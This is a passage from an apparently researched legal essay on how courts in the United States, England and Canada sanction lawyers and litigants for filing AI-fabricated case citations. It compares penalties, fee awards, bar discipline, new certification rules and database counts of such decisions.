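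The lawyer's five filings contained at least 23 invented cases, more than half of them submitted after the warning. At oral argument he reluctantly admitted using AI. He estimated that 90% of his citations were accurate, which would mean two bad ones in a brief with 20. He also argued that the fakes weren't "germane" to the appeal.

New York's state courts have their own rule on frivolous conduct, which requires judges to consider whether a lawyer continued after someone pointed out the problem. Fisher wrote that the lawyer's persistence troubled the court most. The judges fined the lawyer $5,000 for the fake authorities and another $2,500 for pursuing a baseless appeal, and fined the client $2,500. According to Fisher, this was the first appellate decision in New York on sanctions for misusing generative AI.

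The apology does not explain the whole difference between the two cases, since *LeTennier* involved far more fakes and the borrower had already made at least seven motions attacking the foreclosure. Still, *LeTennier* fits Feldman's finding that serious consequences were more common when lawyers misled the court or shifted blame. So does *Whiting*, where Bush listed the lawyers' defiance of the order and their attacks on the court among his reasons for fining them $15,000 each, and remarked that most people caught citing fake cases had apologised.

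### Whether the other side should have caught it

Judges have also begun to criticise lawyers who fail to notice an opponent's fake citations. The ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* (June 2026) traces the trend to *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California case in which nearly all the legal quotations in a brief were fake. The appeals court fined the lawyer who filed it $10,000 and found the appeal frivolous, which would normally support awarding fees to the winning side. The court refused to award them because the winners' lawyers had not alerted it to the fakes and seemed to have learned of them from the court.

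In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota judge called it "troubling" that a lawyer had missed invented cases cited by the other side. The judge wrote that a court should not be "the last line of defense" (order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The lawyer avoided a sanction because he had not cited any of the cases himself.

In a third decision, the client lost an argument on appeal. The case was a California dispute over custody of a dog, in which one side's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The other side's lawyer replied without noticing, then drafted a proposed court order citing the same two cases, and the judge signed it. When that side appealed, the appeals court agreed that relying on fake cases was an error but held that the party had lost the right to complain about it. This lawyer, though, had not only overlooked the fake cases but also cited them in her own draft order.

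Lawyers do not yet have a formal duty to check an opponent's citations. EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) concludes that Rule 11 would not apply to lawyers who merely miss an opponent's fabricated citations, unless they cite the fake cases in a signed response. Some commentators look for a duty in the professional conduct rules. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty* relies on a California rule that requires lawyers to report credible evidence of another lawyer's dishonesty or reckless misrepresentation. But that rule applies to lawyers who know of the evidence. It doesn't clearly require anyone to look for it, and a careless citation may be neither dishonest nor reckless.

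April Dawson, a law school dean who tracks these decisions, gives a better argument. She told the ABA Journal that lawyers who represent their clients properly read the cases their opponents rely on, and so will discover that some don't exist. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, sees "somewhat of a slippery slope" in sanctioning lawyers whose own papers are accurate, but he accepts that judges may deny their requests if the lawyers seem not to have done the necessary research.

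The opposing party also pays for checking citations. On the assumptions in Section 5, looking up 20 citations takes about 50 minutes, which lawyers who charge by the hour will bill to their own client. If one brief in a hundred contained an invented case, opponents would spend about 83 hours on lookups for each bad brief they found. The clients paying for those hours have done nothing wrong, and after *Noland* they may also be unable to recover their fees if their lawyer misses a fabricated citation.

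Checking an opponent's main authorities takes less extra work than checking the minor ones, since a competent lawyer has to read the main ones anyway to answer them. It is reasonable to expect lawyers to notice when one of those doesn't exist, and the lawyers in *Noland* had plenty of chances because the brief they were answering was full of false quotations. Expecting them to check every minor citation is harder to justify, because the lawyer who filed the brief has already promised the court that somebody did. If judges want opponents to do this work, they should make the lawyer who cited the fake pay for it. In *Whiting*, where the city's lawyers had raised the problem in a footnote, Judge Bush ordered the other side's lawyers to pay the city's reasonable legal fees for all three appeals.

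## Setting the penalty

Judges have no fixed penalty for fake citations. Rule 11 only limits a sanction to what will deter the lawyer, and others in a similar position, from repeating the conduct. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Judge Anna Manasco applied almost the same test under her court's inherent authority, looking for the mildest penalty likely to deter. She removed three lawyers from the case, while other judges applying a similar standard have imposed sanctions of $1,000.

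### What judges weigh

Penalties do not rise in proportion to the number of fakes. A federal judge in Ohio ordered Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, to pay $7,500 after she cited four invented cases, or $1,875 per case, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). In *LeTennier* (see Section 6), the judges imposed $5,000 for at least 23 invented cases, or at most about $217 each. In *Noland v. Land* (2025), the California Court of Appeal imposed a $10,000 fine over an opening brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were fabricated, or about $476 per fabricated quotation. A careless half hour with a chatbot can produce one fake or twenty, so the count is a poor measure of how badly the lawyer behaved, though it better reflects how much time other people lost looking up each one.

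The lawyer's conduct after the first warning usually matters more (see Section 6). Most of the lawyers on Manasco's list of earlier cases who promptly admitted the problem paid between $500 and $3,000. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), a trademark dispute in New York, Judge Failla sanctioned a lawyer at the other extreme. A co-defendant's lawyer emailed him in June 2025 with a list of false citations in his brief and asked him to withdraw the brief by the next day. Instead, he asked the other lawyer to check his replacement brief, and falsely claimed to have told the court about the problem.

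When Judge Failla ordered the lawyer to explain himself, he compared lawyers to the scribes of ancient Assyria and attributed a quotation to *Mata v. Avianca* that came from a web article about the case. While waiting for his hearing, he filed another brief that cited a non-existent case. At the hearing, Failla remarked that a quarter of the cases in his first brief did not exist, and he corrected her, saying it was 14 out of 60.

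Failla used a five-factor test that federal courts in New York apply before ending a case as a punishment. The factors are whether the lawyer acted in bad faith, how much the misconduct harmed others, whether it formed a pattern, whether and when the lawyer corrected it, and whether it is likely to happen again. She found against him on all five.

A record of earlier misconduct also raises the penalty. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Bush noted that Tennessee's highest court had publicly censured one of the two lawyers in 2017 for a lack of candour. In August 2025, while the two were writing their appeal briefs, a federal trial court suspended the other for five years for lying to it. They were partly appealing an earlier set of sanctions. Bush also set the fines higher because the fake citations ran through three appeals. Repetition within a single case can be enough to raise the penalty.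 A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from an insurance dispute after finding fictitious citations in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

Experience and good resources tend to count against a lawyer. The lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* worked for Butler Snow, a large firm whose general counsel had warned every lawyer about invented output in June 2023. They had the best legal databases, and the partner who used ChatGPT admitted he knew the firm's policy and broke it. Judge Manasco thought a fine and a reprimand would not be enough if lawyers with these advantages still cited fake cases.

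She also looked at what each person had done. The partner had added ChatGPT's citations to two drafts. A second lawyer had written, signed and filed the motions, checking the partner's additions only for grammar and typing errors. The head of the group had let his name appear on both motions without checking either. Within about three hours of the judge's order, he asked to skip the hearing. Manasco gave all three the same penalty. She released an associate who had only been copied on drafts, and another lawyer whose name a colleague had added by mistake.

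Judges disagree about whether to penalize lawyers who sign a filing late and know little about how it was prepared. The Delaware magistrate judge mentioned in Section 5 spared the local counsel who had received the brief at the last minute. In *Versant Funding*, a Florida case on Manasco's list, the judge fined local counsel for submitting a filing without checking it, although that lawyer had taken no part in drafting it with AI.

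Steps taken after the error can reduce a penalty. Butler Snow hired another firm to check every filing with citations that the lawyers involved had made since April 2023 in Alabama's federal courts and the appeals court above them. Manasco cited the results as a reason not to suspend the three lawyers from practising in her district. She also credited the partner for a plan to teach law students about the risks of AI.

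Manasco refused to reduce the penalty on two other grounds. The firm pointed out that its corrected motions cited real cases for the same points of law, but she called this "a stroke of pure luck" and worried that a reduction would encourage lawyers who are already sure of the law to skip checking their citations. She also gave no credit for embarrassing press coverage, because disciplining lawyers is not the media's job. Both refusals seem right. A lawyer who happens to be correct has taken the same risk as one who isn't, and press coverage depends more on how newsworthy the client is than on how bad the conduct was.

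### Ten decisions compared

The table includes two decisions not yet described. In *Payne v. State*, Land (2026) wrote for Georgia's highest court about a prosecutor whose invented cases ended up in a judge's order. In Mississippi, a federal judge found AI errors in both sides' briefs in a dispute over a lawyer's fees. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* and Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs* (2026) both cover the case.

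| Decision | Facts | Penalty | Main reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lacey v. State Farm*, California, May 2025 | AI-generated false statements of law | Law firms pay $31,100 | Repays the defendants' fees and costs | *Johnson v. Dunn* |
| *Johnson v. Dunn*, Alabama, July 2025 | Five false citations in two motions | Three lawyers reprimanded, removed from the case and referred to the bar | Fines had not worked, and the lawyers ignored many warnings | *Johnson v. Dunn* |
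| *Noland*, California, September 2025 | 21 of 23 quotations fabricated in one brief | $10,000 | Frivolous brief; client unaware | California Court of Appeal |
| Wilson's suit against Cleveland, Ohio, October 2025 | Four invented cases, seven misrepresented | $7,500 | Frivolous conduct | Court News Ohio |
| *Flycatcher*, New York, February 2026 | False citations in three filings | Client loses by default; lawyer faces a fee claim | Bad faith that continued after warnings | Failla |
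| *Whiting*, Sixth Circuit, March 2026 | Over two dozen fake citations and misstatements in three appeals | $15,000 each, the city's fees and double costs | Defiance and earlier misconduct | Bush |
| *Payne*, Georgia, May 2026 | Prosecutor's false citations reached a judge's order | Six-month suspension from one court, 12 hours of training | Many false citations, none checked | Land |
| Fee dispute with the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, June 2026 | AI errors from both sides | All four lawyers removed | Both sides had behaved alike | Law360 |
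| Insurance dispute, Massachusetts, 2026 | Fictitious citations in three filings | Lawyer barred from the case, pays costs of up to $10,000 | Repetition | Law360 |
| Brief in Delaware, November 2026 | AI-invented authorities | $3,000 sanctions against two of three lawyers | Third lawyer got the brief late and accepted blame | Law360 |

These decisions are among the better known, and they are harsher than average. The usual penalty in the first half of 2025 was closer to the $1,000 fines on Manasco's list. The $10,000 sanction in *Noland* was twice the largest fine Manasco had found two months earlier, although the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) law blog described it as standard.

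In three of the ten decisions, the judge removed lawyers from the case. A removed lawyer loses all future work on the case, and the client may have to pay new lawyers to learn it. Judge Manasco avoided most of this problem because the Alabama Attorney General's office had lawyers ready to take over, some of whom already represented other defendants. She paused the case for 30 days. A private client with one lawyer and little money would find a change of lawyer much harder.

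### How courts calculate fee awards

Courts usually start calculating a fee award by multiplying a reasonable number of hours by a reasonable hourly rate. Deciding which hours to count is more difficult.

Suppose the opponent's lawyer charges $400 an hour and spends 60 hours on an appeal, including eight hours finding the fake cases and telling the court about them. The award is $3,200 if the judge counts only those eight hours and $24,000 if the judge counts the whole appeal. Most of the fines in the table are smaller than the $20,800 difference.

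In *Whiting*, Bush explained that courts often award only the fees that the losing party "foisted on the winner", but he counted all three appeals in full because the misconduct was so widespread that he considered them almost entirely frivolous. The appellate rule would have let him award whatever the city's lawyers had charged, reasonable or not. He then doubled the city's costs, which are a short list of expenses set by statute, such as copying and transcripts.

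The city had seven days to file an account of its fees and costs with supporting documents, and the two lawyers then had seven days to object. Each lawyer was liable for the full amount, so the city could collect all of it from either one. If the lawyers couldn't pay, they had to explain their finances in a sealed affidavit.

Dinsmore & Shohl's *6th Circuit Court Of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions For Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* (2026) puts the total at over $100,000. If that includes the two fines, the fees and doubled costs came to more than $70,000, more than twice the fines. The law firm published its article 13 days after the decision, when the lawyers may still have had a day left to object, so the final amount may be different. The brief in one of these appeals argued about how to calculate fees and quoted the Supreme Court's decision in *Fox v. Vice* three times on the need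 to limit fee awards, but none of the quotations appears in that decision.

The law firms in *Lacey* paid $31,100 in fees and costs, about six times the largest fine on Manasco's list. A judge can cap the award, as the Massachusetts judge did at $10,000, which avoids an argument over every hour billed.

The person who deserves compensation may be someone other than the main opponent. In *Flycatcher*, the lawyer who filed the fake citations represented one defendant, and the lawyer who caught them represented another. Failla gave the second lawyer 30 days to apply for his fees.

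### Bar discipline and the Wilson case

A court sanctions a lawyer for conduct in one case, while bar discipline covers everything the lawyer has done, because it decides whether they should keep their licence to practise. In *Whiting*, Bush cites the American Bar Association's standards for discipline. Under these standards, the penalty depends on which duty the lawyer broke, their state of mind, how much injury the breach caused or could have caused, and any aggravating or mitigating circumstances. Suspension is generally recommended when a lawyer who has already been reprimanded does something similar that causes or could cause harm.

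It is often difficult to discipline a lawyer for citing fake cases because of the lawyer's state of mind. Manasco doubted that Alabama's duty of candour (see Section 1) covered the three lawyers before her, because none of them had known that the cases were fake. Alabama's highest court had not decided the point, so she left it open, but she still referred them to the state bar. A bar authority usually has a stronger case about what the lawyer said after someone raised the problem.

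This was true of Wilson, whom the Ohio Supreme Court suspended indefinitely on 24 November 2026. Two weeks after she filed her brief in the Cleveland lawsuit, the city told the court that four of her cases did not exist. The judge gave her until September 2025 to supply copies or explain why she couldn't. She sent 1,395 pages of case law that included none of the four. At a contempt hearing, she first refused to admit that the cases were invented and offered three others, with different courts, years or names. She did not admit that she had used AI until the judge asked.

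The judge fined her $7,500 and ordered her to send the decision to her client, the local bar association and the state court where the lawsuit had started. She agreed to pay $250 a month, but by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026 she had paid nothing and had not sent the decision to the state court. The disciplinary board found that she had broken the rules against making legally unsupported claims and against knowingly disobeying a court.

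The fake cases were a small part of the case against her, although the headline on the court's own news site puts them first. The bar association's complaint covered five client matters, including the Cleveland lawsuit. In another, she represented a couple in a dispute with a roofing company. The couple later won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her, and a court ordered her to pay the roofing company's lawyer more than $14,000. The AI penalty was just over 1% of the more than $647,000 she owed in all. Her case is therefore weak evidence that a lawyer will lose their licence over four invented citations, though it is better evidence that hiding them and then ignoring the penalty will make an existing disciplinary case worse.

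The Georgia prosecutor in *Payne* acknowledged more than 20 false or misattributed citations in her work for the trial court, about twice Wilson's 11. The Georgia Supreme Court suspended her only from appearing in that court, for six months, and she must take 12 extra hours of training before she can ask to return. That decision came six months before Wilson's suspension. Like Wilson, she first denied the problem, but she gave a fairly full account nine days later, and the court did not mention any neglected clients or unpaid penalties.

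The comparison is incomplete because the Georgia court was protecting its own proceedings and left the state bar free to go further. Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case* (2026) reports that the prosecutor's office had already suspended her from her job and filed a complaint with the bar.

### When the client pays for the lawyer's mistake

Most judges try to avoid punishing the client. The court in *Noland* could have dismissed the appeal but decided it on its merits, because the other side had already answered the client's arguments and nothing suggested that she knew about the fabrications. The court also had a copy of its opinion sent to her, according to McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State’s First Published Opinion* (2025). Bush, Manasco and the judge in Wilson's case also declined to punish the clients. The client in *LeTennier*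 was fined, but for the baseless appeal, and he had filed several motions himself, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*.

*Flycatcher* is the main exception. Failla struck the defendant company's motion to dismiss and entered a default judgment against it, so the company lost without a ruling on its arguments. Only the amount of damages is left to decide. She relied on an old Supreme Court rule that people who choose a lawyer are bound by what the lawyer does.

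This result is hard on the client. Failla did not find that the company had done anything wrong, and a judgment against a client punishes the lawyer only indirectly. There is a case for it, because the other parties had spent months dealing with unreliable filings and Failla had warned that default was possible. She also wrote that she had considered lesser penalties, but she doesn't explain in her legal analysis why removing the lawyer and giving the company a month to find another, as Manasco did, would not have been enough.

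The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that the company's remedy would presumably be to sue its lawyer for malpractice. To win, a client generally has to prove that a competent lawyer would have got a better result. The *Flycatcher* client can point to a judgment that its lawyer's conduct directly caused, but it would probably still have to show that it had a decent defence to the original claims. The client in *Noland* would have a much weaker claim because the court rejected her arguments on their merits. Real citations would probably not have won the appeal, and her loss may be limited to what she paid for the briefs.

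A client who wins a judgment may still not get paid. The couple with the damaged roof have a $625,000 judgment against a lawyer who hadn't paid any of her court-ordered penalties by March 2026. Most American states don't require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance, and policies typically cover harm to clients but exclude court fines and deliberate dishonesty. A client's claim is therefore more likely to be covered if the lawyer forgot to check a citation than if the lawyer lied about it afterwards.

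In some courts, a judge must find bad faith before imposing a penalty (see Section 6), and an insurer might use that finding to refuse a claim. The clients with the worst lawyers may then be the least likely to recover anything. Anyone hiring a lawyer can reduce this risk a little by asking whether the lawyer has insurance.

### An invented case in a judge's order

In *Payne v. State*, the judge also missed the false citations. A Georgia court had sentenced Hannah Payne to life in prison plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, and she asked for a new trial. The prosecutor opposed her request in a brief that cited non-existent cases and misdescribed real ones. Judges often ask a lawyer to draft an order for them to sign, and the prosecutor also prepared most of the order that refused Payne's request. The judge issued it in September 2025 with the false citations in it.

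The justices of Georgia's highest court raised the problem when they heard Payne's appeal in March 2026. The prosecutor told them that she didn't believe the citations had been in her draft and that the order "was revised". She later acknowledged in an affidavit that she had used AI to draft both the briefs and the order and hadn't verified the citations it generated. The justices had identified nine false citations in the order. She and the court found others, including two more in the order, which brings its total to at least 11. She also withdrew nine authorities from her brief in the appeal.

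The court cancelled the order and sent the case back for a new one, which neither side's lawyer may write. It told trial judges to review draft orders carefully, since a lawyer may have used AI to prepare them. Payne's conviction stands in the meantime, but she has to wait for a second ruling on her request and, if she loses again, a second appeal.

Two justices dissented from one part of the decision. They would not have criticised the elected district attorney, because she had apologised, disciplined the prosecutor and promised new rules, and because she has to be able to trust her staff. The majority replied that it had admonished her office, not her personally. Fining the office would have achieved less, since taxpayers would have paid the fine.

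A fake case is more dangerous in an order than in a brief, because readers expect a brief to be one-sided but expect a judge to have checked the law. A lawyer who later cites the order for the same point would be citing a real decision. Of the steps in Section 5's check, only looking up the cases the order relies on would reveal the fake one. Payne also had no control over what the prosecutor drafted.

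### Penalties in England

English judges have a similar range of penalties. The leading decision is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, from June 2025. A junior barrister cited five non-existent cases in a claim about housing for a homeless man. A judge first ordered the barrister and the law centre that had hired her to pay £2,000 each under a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers personally pay for costs caused by their improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct. Such an order resembles an American fee award limited to the time that the fake citations wasted, but carelessness can be enough to justify it.

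Two senior judges then considered whether to go further, listing options from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and a referral to the police. They concluded that the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them, partly because she was so junior and there were questions about her training and supervision. They referred her to her regulator. Their leniency towards an inexperienced lawyer is consistent with Manasco's view that experience is a reason for severity.

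In November 2026, the Guardian reported that an English prosecutor, like her Georgian counterpart, had cited an imaginary case. The prosecutor, a senior lawyer for the Crown Prosecution Service, gave the High Court a reference that apparently came from an AI answer in an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the extract in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a post on an Irish political blog.

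In most known British cases, the people responsible were representing themselves. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, classifies 64% of entries as people representing themselves and 18% as lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lawyers account for a much larger share worldwide, with more than 800 of the roughly 2,000 decisions that Hicks cites from Charlotin's database. The difference is probably partly because nearly half of Lee's entries come from employment tribunals and the First-tier Tribunal, where many people appear without a lawyer. Lee, a barrister, also includes suspected and disputed cases, and he warns that the percentages don't show which group makes more errors. About 18 entries for lawyers are too few to show whether English judges are stricter than American ones.

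### Too light, or uneven?

Manasco and Bush both think earlier penalties were too small, partly because fines have not stopped other lawyers (see Section 8). Manasco also argued that a modest fine does not reflect the seriousness of giving a court made-up law, and that it has little effect on a lawyer whose client keeps paying. According to *When AI Policies Fail*, a retired judge's commentary (Artigliere, 2025), Alabama had paid Butler Snow more than $40 million since 2020, so a $5,000 fine would have been less than one eight-thousandth of that.

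The fine is rarely the whole penalty. Manasco ordered the three lawyers to give her decision to every client, opposing lawyer and judge in all their pending cases, and to every lawyer in their firm. Even a lawyer fined only $1,000 is named in a public decision that future clients can find by searching for the lawyer's name. That is probably enough punishment for someone who made one mistake and admitted it at once.

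The opposing complaint is that penalties are uneven and fall hardest on small practices. The first claim is well supported. Local counsel were fined in Florida but not in Delaware for much the same conduct. Michael Cohen's lawyer paid nothing for three invented cases (see Section 6), while Wilson owed $7,500 for four. The rules on state of mind and the lawyers' honesty explain some of the difference, but a lawyer would still find it hard to predict the penalty within a factor of ten.

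There is less evidence for the second half. Nine in ten of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample had 25 lawyers or fewer (see Section 4), but that describes who gets caught, not how judges treat them. The harshest treatment in *Johnson v. Dunn* went to lawyers at a large firm, partly because they had so much help available. Lack of money is also a weaker excuse than it sounds. The *Flycatcher* lawyer said he had given up a research subscription because of its cost, but admitted he had another way to use Westlaw and Lexis. The case he got wrong was one he had cited correctly before.

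Small practices have two disadvantages. A $15,000 fine might be several weeks' income for a lawyer working alone, but a minor expense for a partner in a large firm. Large firms can also buy some of the things that reduce a penalty. Butler Snow paid for an outside investigation that Manasco thought was "no doubt extremely expensive", and its results helped to keep the firm's lawyers from being suspended. Butler Snow's policies and training got the firm itself released, much as they did for Richards, Layton & Finger in Delaware (see Section 5), but a lawyer who works alone has no separate firm to release.

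Judges could reduce both problems without making penalties lighter. They could first make the lawyer pay for the hours wasted on the fake citations, an amount that depends on the damage rather than the size of the firm. They could then set any fine according to what the lawyer can afford, using a sealed financial statement like the one Bush allowed. They could also give a lawyer who personally rechecks a year of old briefs as much credit as a firm that hires someone else to do it.

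Researchers could find out whether judges treat small practices more harshly. Pfefferkorn has already recorded firm size in over a hundred cases. If researchers added the penalty, the number of fake citations and how soon the lawyer admitted them, they could compare lawyers who did the same thing at firms of different sizes.

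## Preventing fabricated citations through rules and sanctions

Courts and lawmakers have tried to prevent fabricated citations mainly by making people promise that their citations are real. Nobody has measured whether the promises work. Recorded court decisions about AI-invented material multiplied in 2025 and seem to have become less frequent in 2026, but most of the new rules came too late to explain the decline.

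### Promises to the court

Judges began with standing orders, which apply to everyone who files papers with a particular judge or court. Some orders only give a warning, as when the federal court for southern Texas cautioned lawyers and self-represented people in May 2025 against using AI without checking its output, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Others require people to disclose that they used AI, so that the judge knows which papers to examine closely. Still others require people to certify that they checked the citations, which should prompt them to do the checking.

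*Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) points out that disclosure doesn't tell a judge whether a citation is real, and that people who don't know AI invents cases will sign a certificate in good faith. Disclosure also becomes less useful as more people use AI, because if nearly every brief carries the same disclosure, it can't help a judge choose which ones to check. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

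Several states have gone beyond orders by individual judges.

| Measure | Who it covers | What it requires | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida rule 2.515 | Everyone who signs a filing | A promise that authorities exist and are accurately cited | In force since 15 June 2026 |
| Texas proposal | Everyone who signs a filing | A promise that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Proposed |
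| Connecticut proposal | Lawyers and self-represented people | Independent checks of AI-produced citations and evidence | Proposed |
| California Senate Bill 574 | Lawyers | Personal verification of citations, and disclosure of AI use | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California State Bar's candour amendment | Lawyers | Checks that authorities exist and are accurate | Proposed; needs the state Supreme Court's approval |
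| California rule 10.430 | Courts that allow generative AI | A policy on its use by staff and judges | In force; policies were due by 15 December 2025 |

The rule in the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) replaced differing local orders. Judges can now respond to a false citation with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. Local courts may still warn people about AI but may no longer require them to disclose that they used it or to certify their citations.

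The Florida rule is stricter than Rule 11. Signers promise to the best of their knowledge that the document has good grounds, but their promise about citations has no such qualification, so a signer who honestly believed an invented case was real has still broken it. This avoids the dispute over bad faith that helped Michael Cohen's lawyer escape a penalty (see Section 6), though Florida's judges may still choose not to impose one. It is less clear whether a real case cited for the wrong point is "accurately cited". The Texas proposal, which Demir describes, addresses this more directly by mentioning quotations and holdings. Connecticut's covers only what AI produced, according to eDiscovery Today's *States Are Requiring Lawyers to Verify* (2026).

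California is moving in the opposite direction from Florida on disclosure. Shortly before the final votes, Senate Bill 574 would have required lawyers to tell the court about generative AI use for every document they submit, according to ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification*. It would also have barred briefs from containing any citation that a responsible lawyer had not "personally verified", whether or not AI supplied it. The legislature passed the bill unanimously, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom’s Desk*. The governor signed it on 30 September, according to *What California SB 574 Means for Attorneys Drafting Briefs with GenAI* (2026), a guide from the legal software company TypeLaw.

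An earlier draft required lawyers to have "personally read and verified" each citation, but legislators removed the word "read". A lawyer might now argue that finding the case in a database is enough, though that check would not catch misrepresented holdings. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel worried instead that a personal duty would stop lawyers from delegating the check to junior staff and so raise the price of legal work. ComplexDiscovery noticed an apparent numbering mistake in the bill. California law protects clients from fines for their lawyers' unsupported legal arguments by referring to a numbered paragraph. The bill gave that number to the citation rule, so the protection may now apply to citation violations instead.

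The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add an official comment to the existing ethics rule on candour. Under that comment, the duty of candour would include checking that no authority is fabricated, misstated or taken out of context. A second round of public comment closed on 6 August 2026, and Demir still described the change as a proposal that autumn.

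The state's other rule applies to courts rather than to people who file papers. The policies it requires cover court staff, and judges when they are not deciding cases (California Courts, 2025). Both groups must take reasonable steps to verify AI material and correct invented content, according to ABA Journal's *California's courts must adopt AI policies, judicial council says*. A separate standard covers judges' decisions, so this rule would not have applied to the order with false citations in *Payne* (see Section 7).

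### Do lawyers need new rules?

The argument against new rules is that lawyers already have these duties. Midpage, a legal research company, told the State Bar that the duty of candour already requires lawyers to check authorities. It supported spelling out the duty but objected to singling out AI, because official comments are hard to change once adopted. Indisputably's *California’s Proposed Ethics Rules Emphasize Duty to Avoid AI Hallucinations* likewise describes the proposed comments as explaining existing duties rather than creating new ones. A new rule may well fail to deter lawyers who ignored Rule 11 and years of news stories about invented cases.

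But the existing duties have gaps. Judge Manasco doubted that Alabama's duty of candour covered lawyers who had believed their fake cases were real (see Section 7). California's comment would give a disciplinary authority a better argument against such a lawyer. A rule that applies to every signer also covers people who represent themselves, who have no law licence to lose and have probably never read an ethics opinion.

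The new rules will probably do more to help judges impose penalties than to prevent mistakes. In Florida, anyone who files a signed document automatically makes the required promise, even if they have never seen it. Ontario requires parties to certify in their written argument that every cited case is authentic. This prompts them to consider whether the cases are real, but it doesn't help someone who wrongly believes they are.

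### Training and checks by courts

Training should help most where people don't know that models invent cases. Training is already widespread among lawyers. Even after Richards, Layton & Finger had trained over 200 employees, the chair of its AI subcommittee filed false citations (see Section 5). Doctors with 20 hours of AI training also still followed bad advice (see Section 4). Judges also order training as a penalty. For one Texas bankruptcy case from November 2025, Charlotin lists six hours of training on generative AI, a costs order and a referral to the bar.

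Self-represented people have had much less help. For example, Liu and colleagues note that New Jersey's December 2024 guide for people without a lawyer mentions neither AI nor invented citations. They recommend that courts explain the risk, the possible penalties and how to check a case. These explanations would cost courts little and deal with the problem that Macintosh Zheng identified in certificates.

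Liu and colleagues also propose that courts screen citations automatically at or before filing. Los Angeles already has an AI tool that looks for defects in default judgments, but citation screening is still only a proposal. A court that used only CourtListener would get more false alarms than its clerks could handle. About one in ten real citations in old appeal briefs had no match there (see Section 5). If the gaps were random, a brief with 20 real citations would have an 88% chance of at least one unmatched citation. The court would need to check unmatched citations in a commercial database, or tell filers to check them before the clerk accepts the brief.

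Another proposal would require people to attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite. The legal technology newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina credits the idea to Shay Elbaum in *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). The requirement would cover many of the cases that free databases lack. The lawyers in *Mata* attached invented decisions by filing text that ChatGPT had written, but a court could prevent that by requiring a Westlaw or Lexis copy. Self-represented people would then need access to those services, which many don't have.

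Free access to case law would remove that obstacle, but Canada's experience suggests that it isn't enough, because people who don't suspect a problem don't check citations even when checking is free. Canada has the free CanLII database (see Section 5), yet Macintosh Zheng found seven Canadian decisions about fictitious citations in 2024 and 80 in 2025.

Legal publishers have had more visible success in keeping rulings about fake cases from spreading those cases. Judge Castel attached the invented "Varghese" decision to his ruling in *Mata*. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its text and added links that led to other fake cases. Within days they replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers. Both services now put a warning on rulings that discuss invented citations. By June 2026, only one other court had cited "Varghese",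 in *Fletcher*, as an example of a fake.

### How Charlotin counts cases

Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, started his database in April 2025 to find out whether invented citations were really a problem. Robert reports that Charlotin finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels the details. Each entry records who used AI, what kind of false material they filed, and how the court responded.

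Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, with some exceptions for cases where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote about them. Its coverage also depends on which courts publish their decisions. Coverage is strongest for the United States, but even there the database listed about 720 federal decisions and only 340 state ones by June 2026, although state courts handle far more lawsuits.

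| Date | Decisions listed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | eDiscovery Today |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | eDiscovery Today |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

Charlotin's catching up on older decisions explains part of the early growth, but it can't explain most of it. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) argues that better searching should also have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But about 90% of the 712 decisions came from 2025. The October count, from the legal AI company Vaquill (2026), includes 1,492 American decisions, about two-thirds of the total.

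Most of the people responsible have no lawyer, though the share varies between counts.

| Collection | Entries | Self-represented | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, to June 2026 (UNC Law Library, from Charlotin's data) | 1,058 | about 60% | about 40% |
| Canada, January 2024 to March 2026 (Macintosh Zheng) | 111 | 78% | at most 22% |
| United Kingdom, to October 2026 (Lee) | 100 | 64% | 18% |

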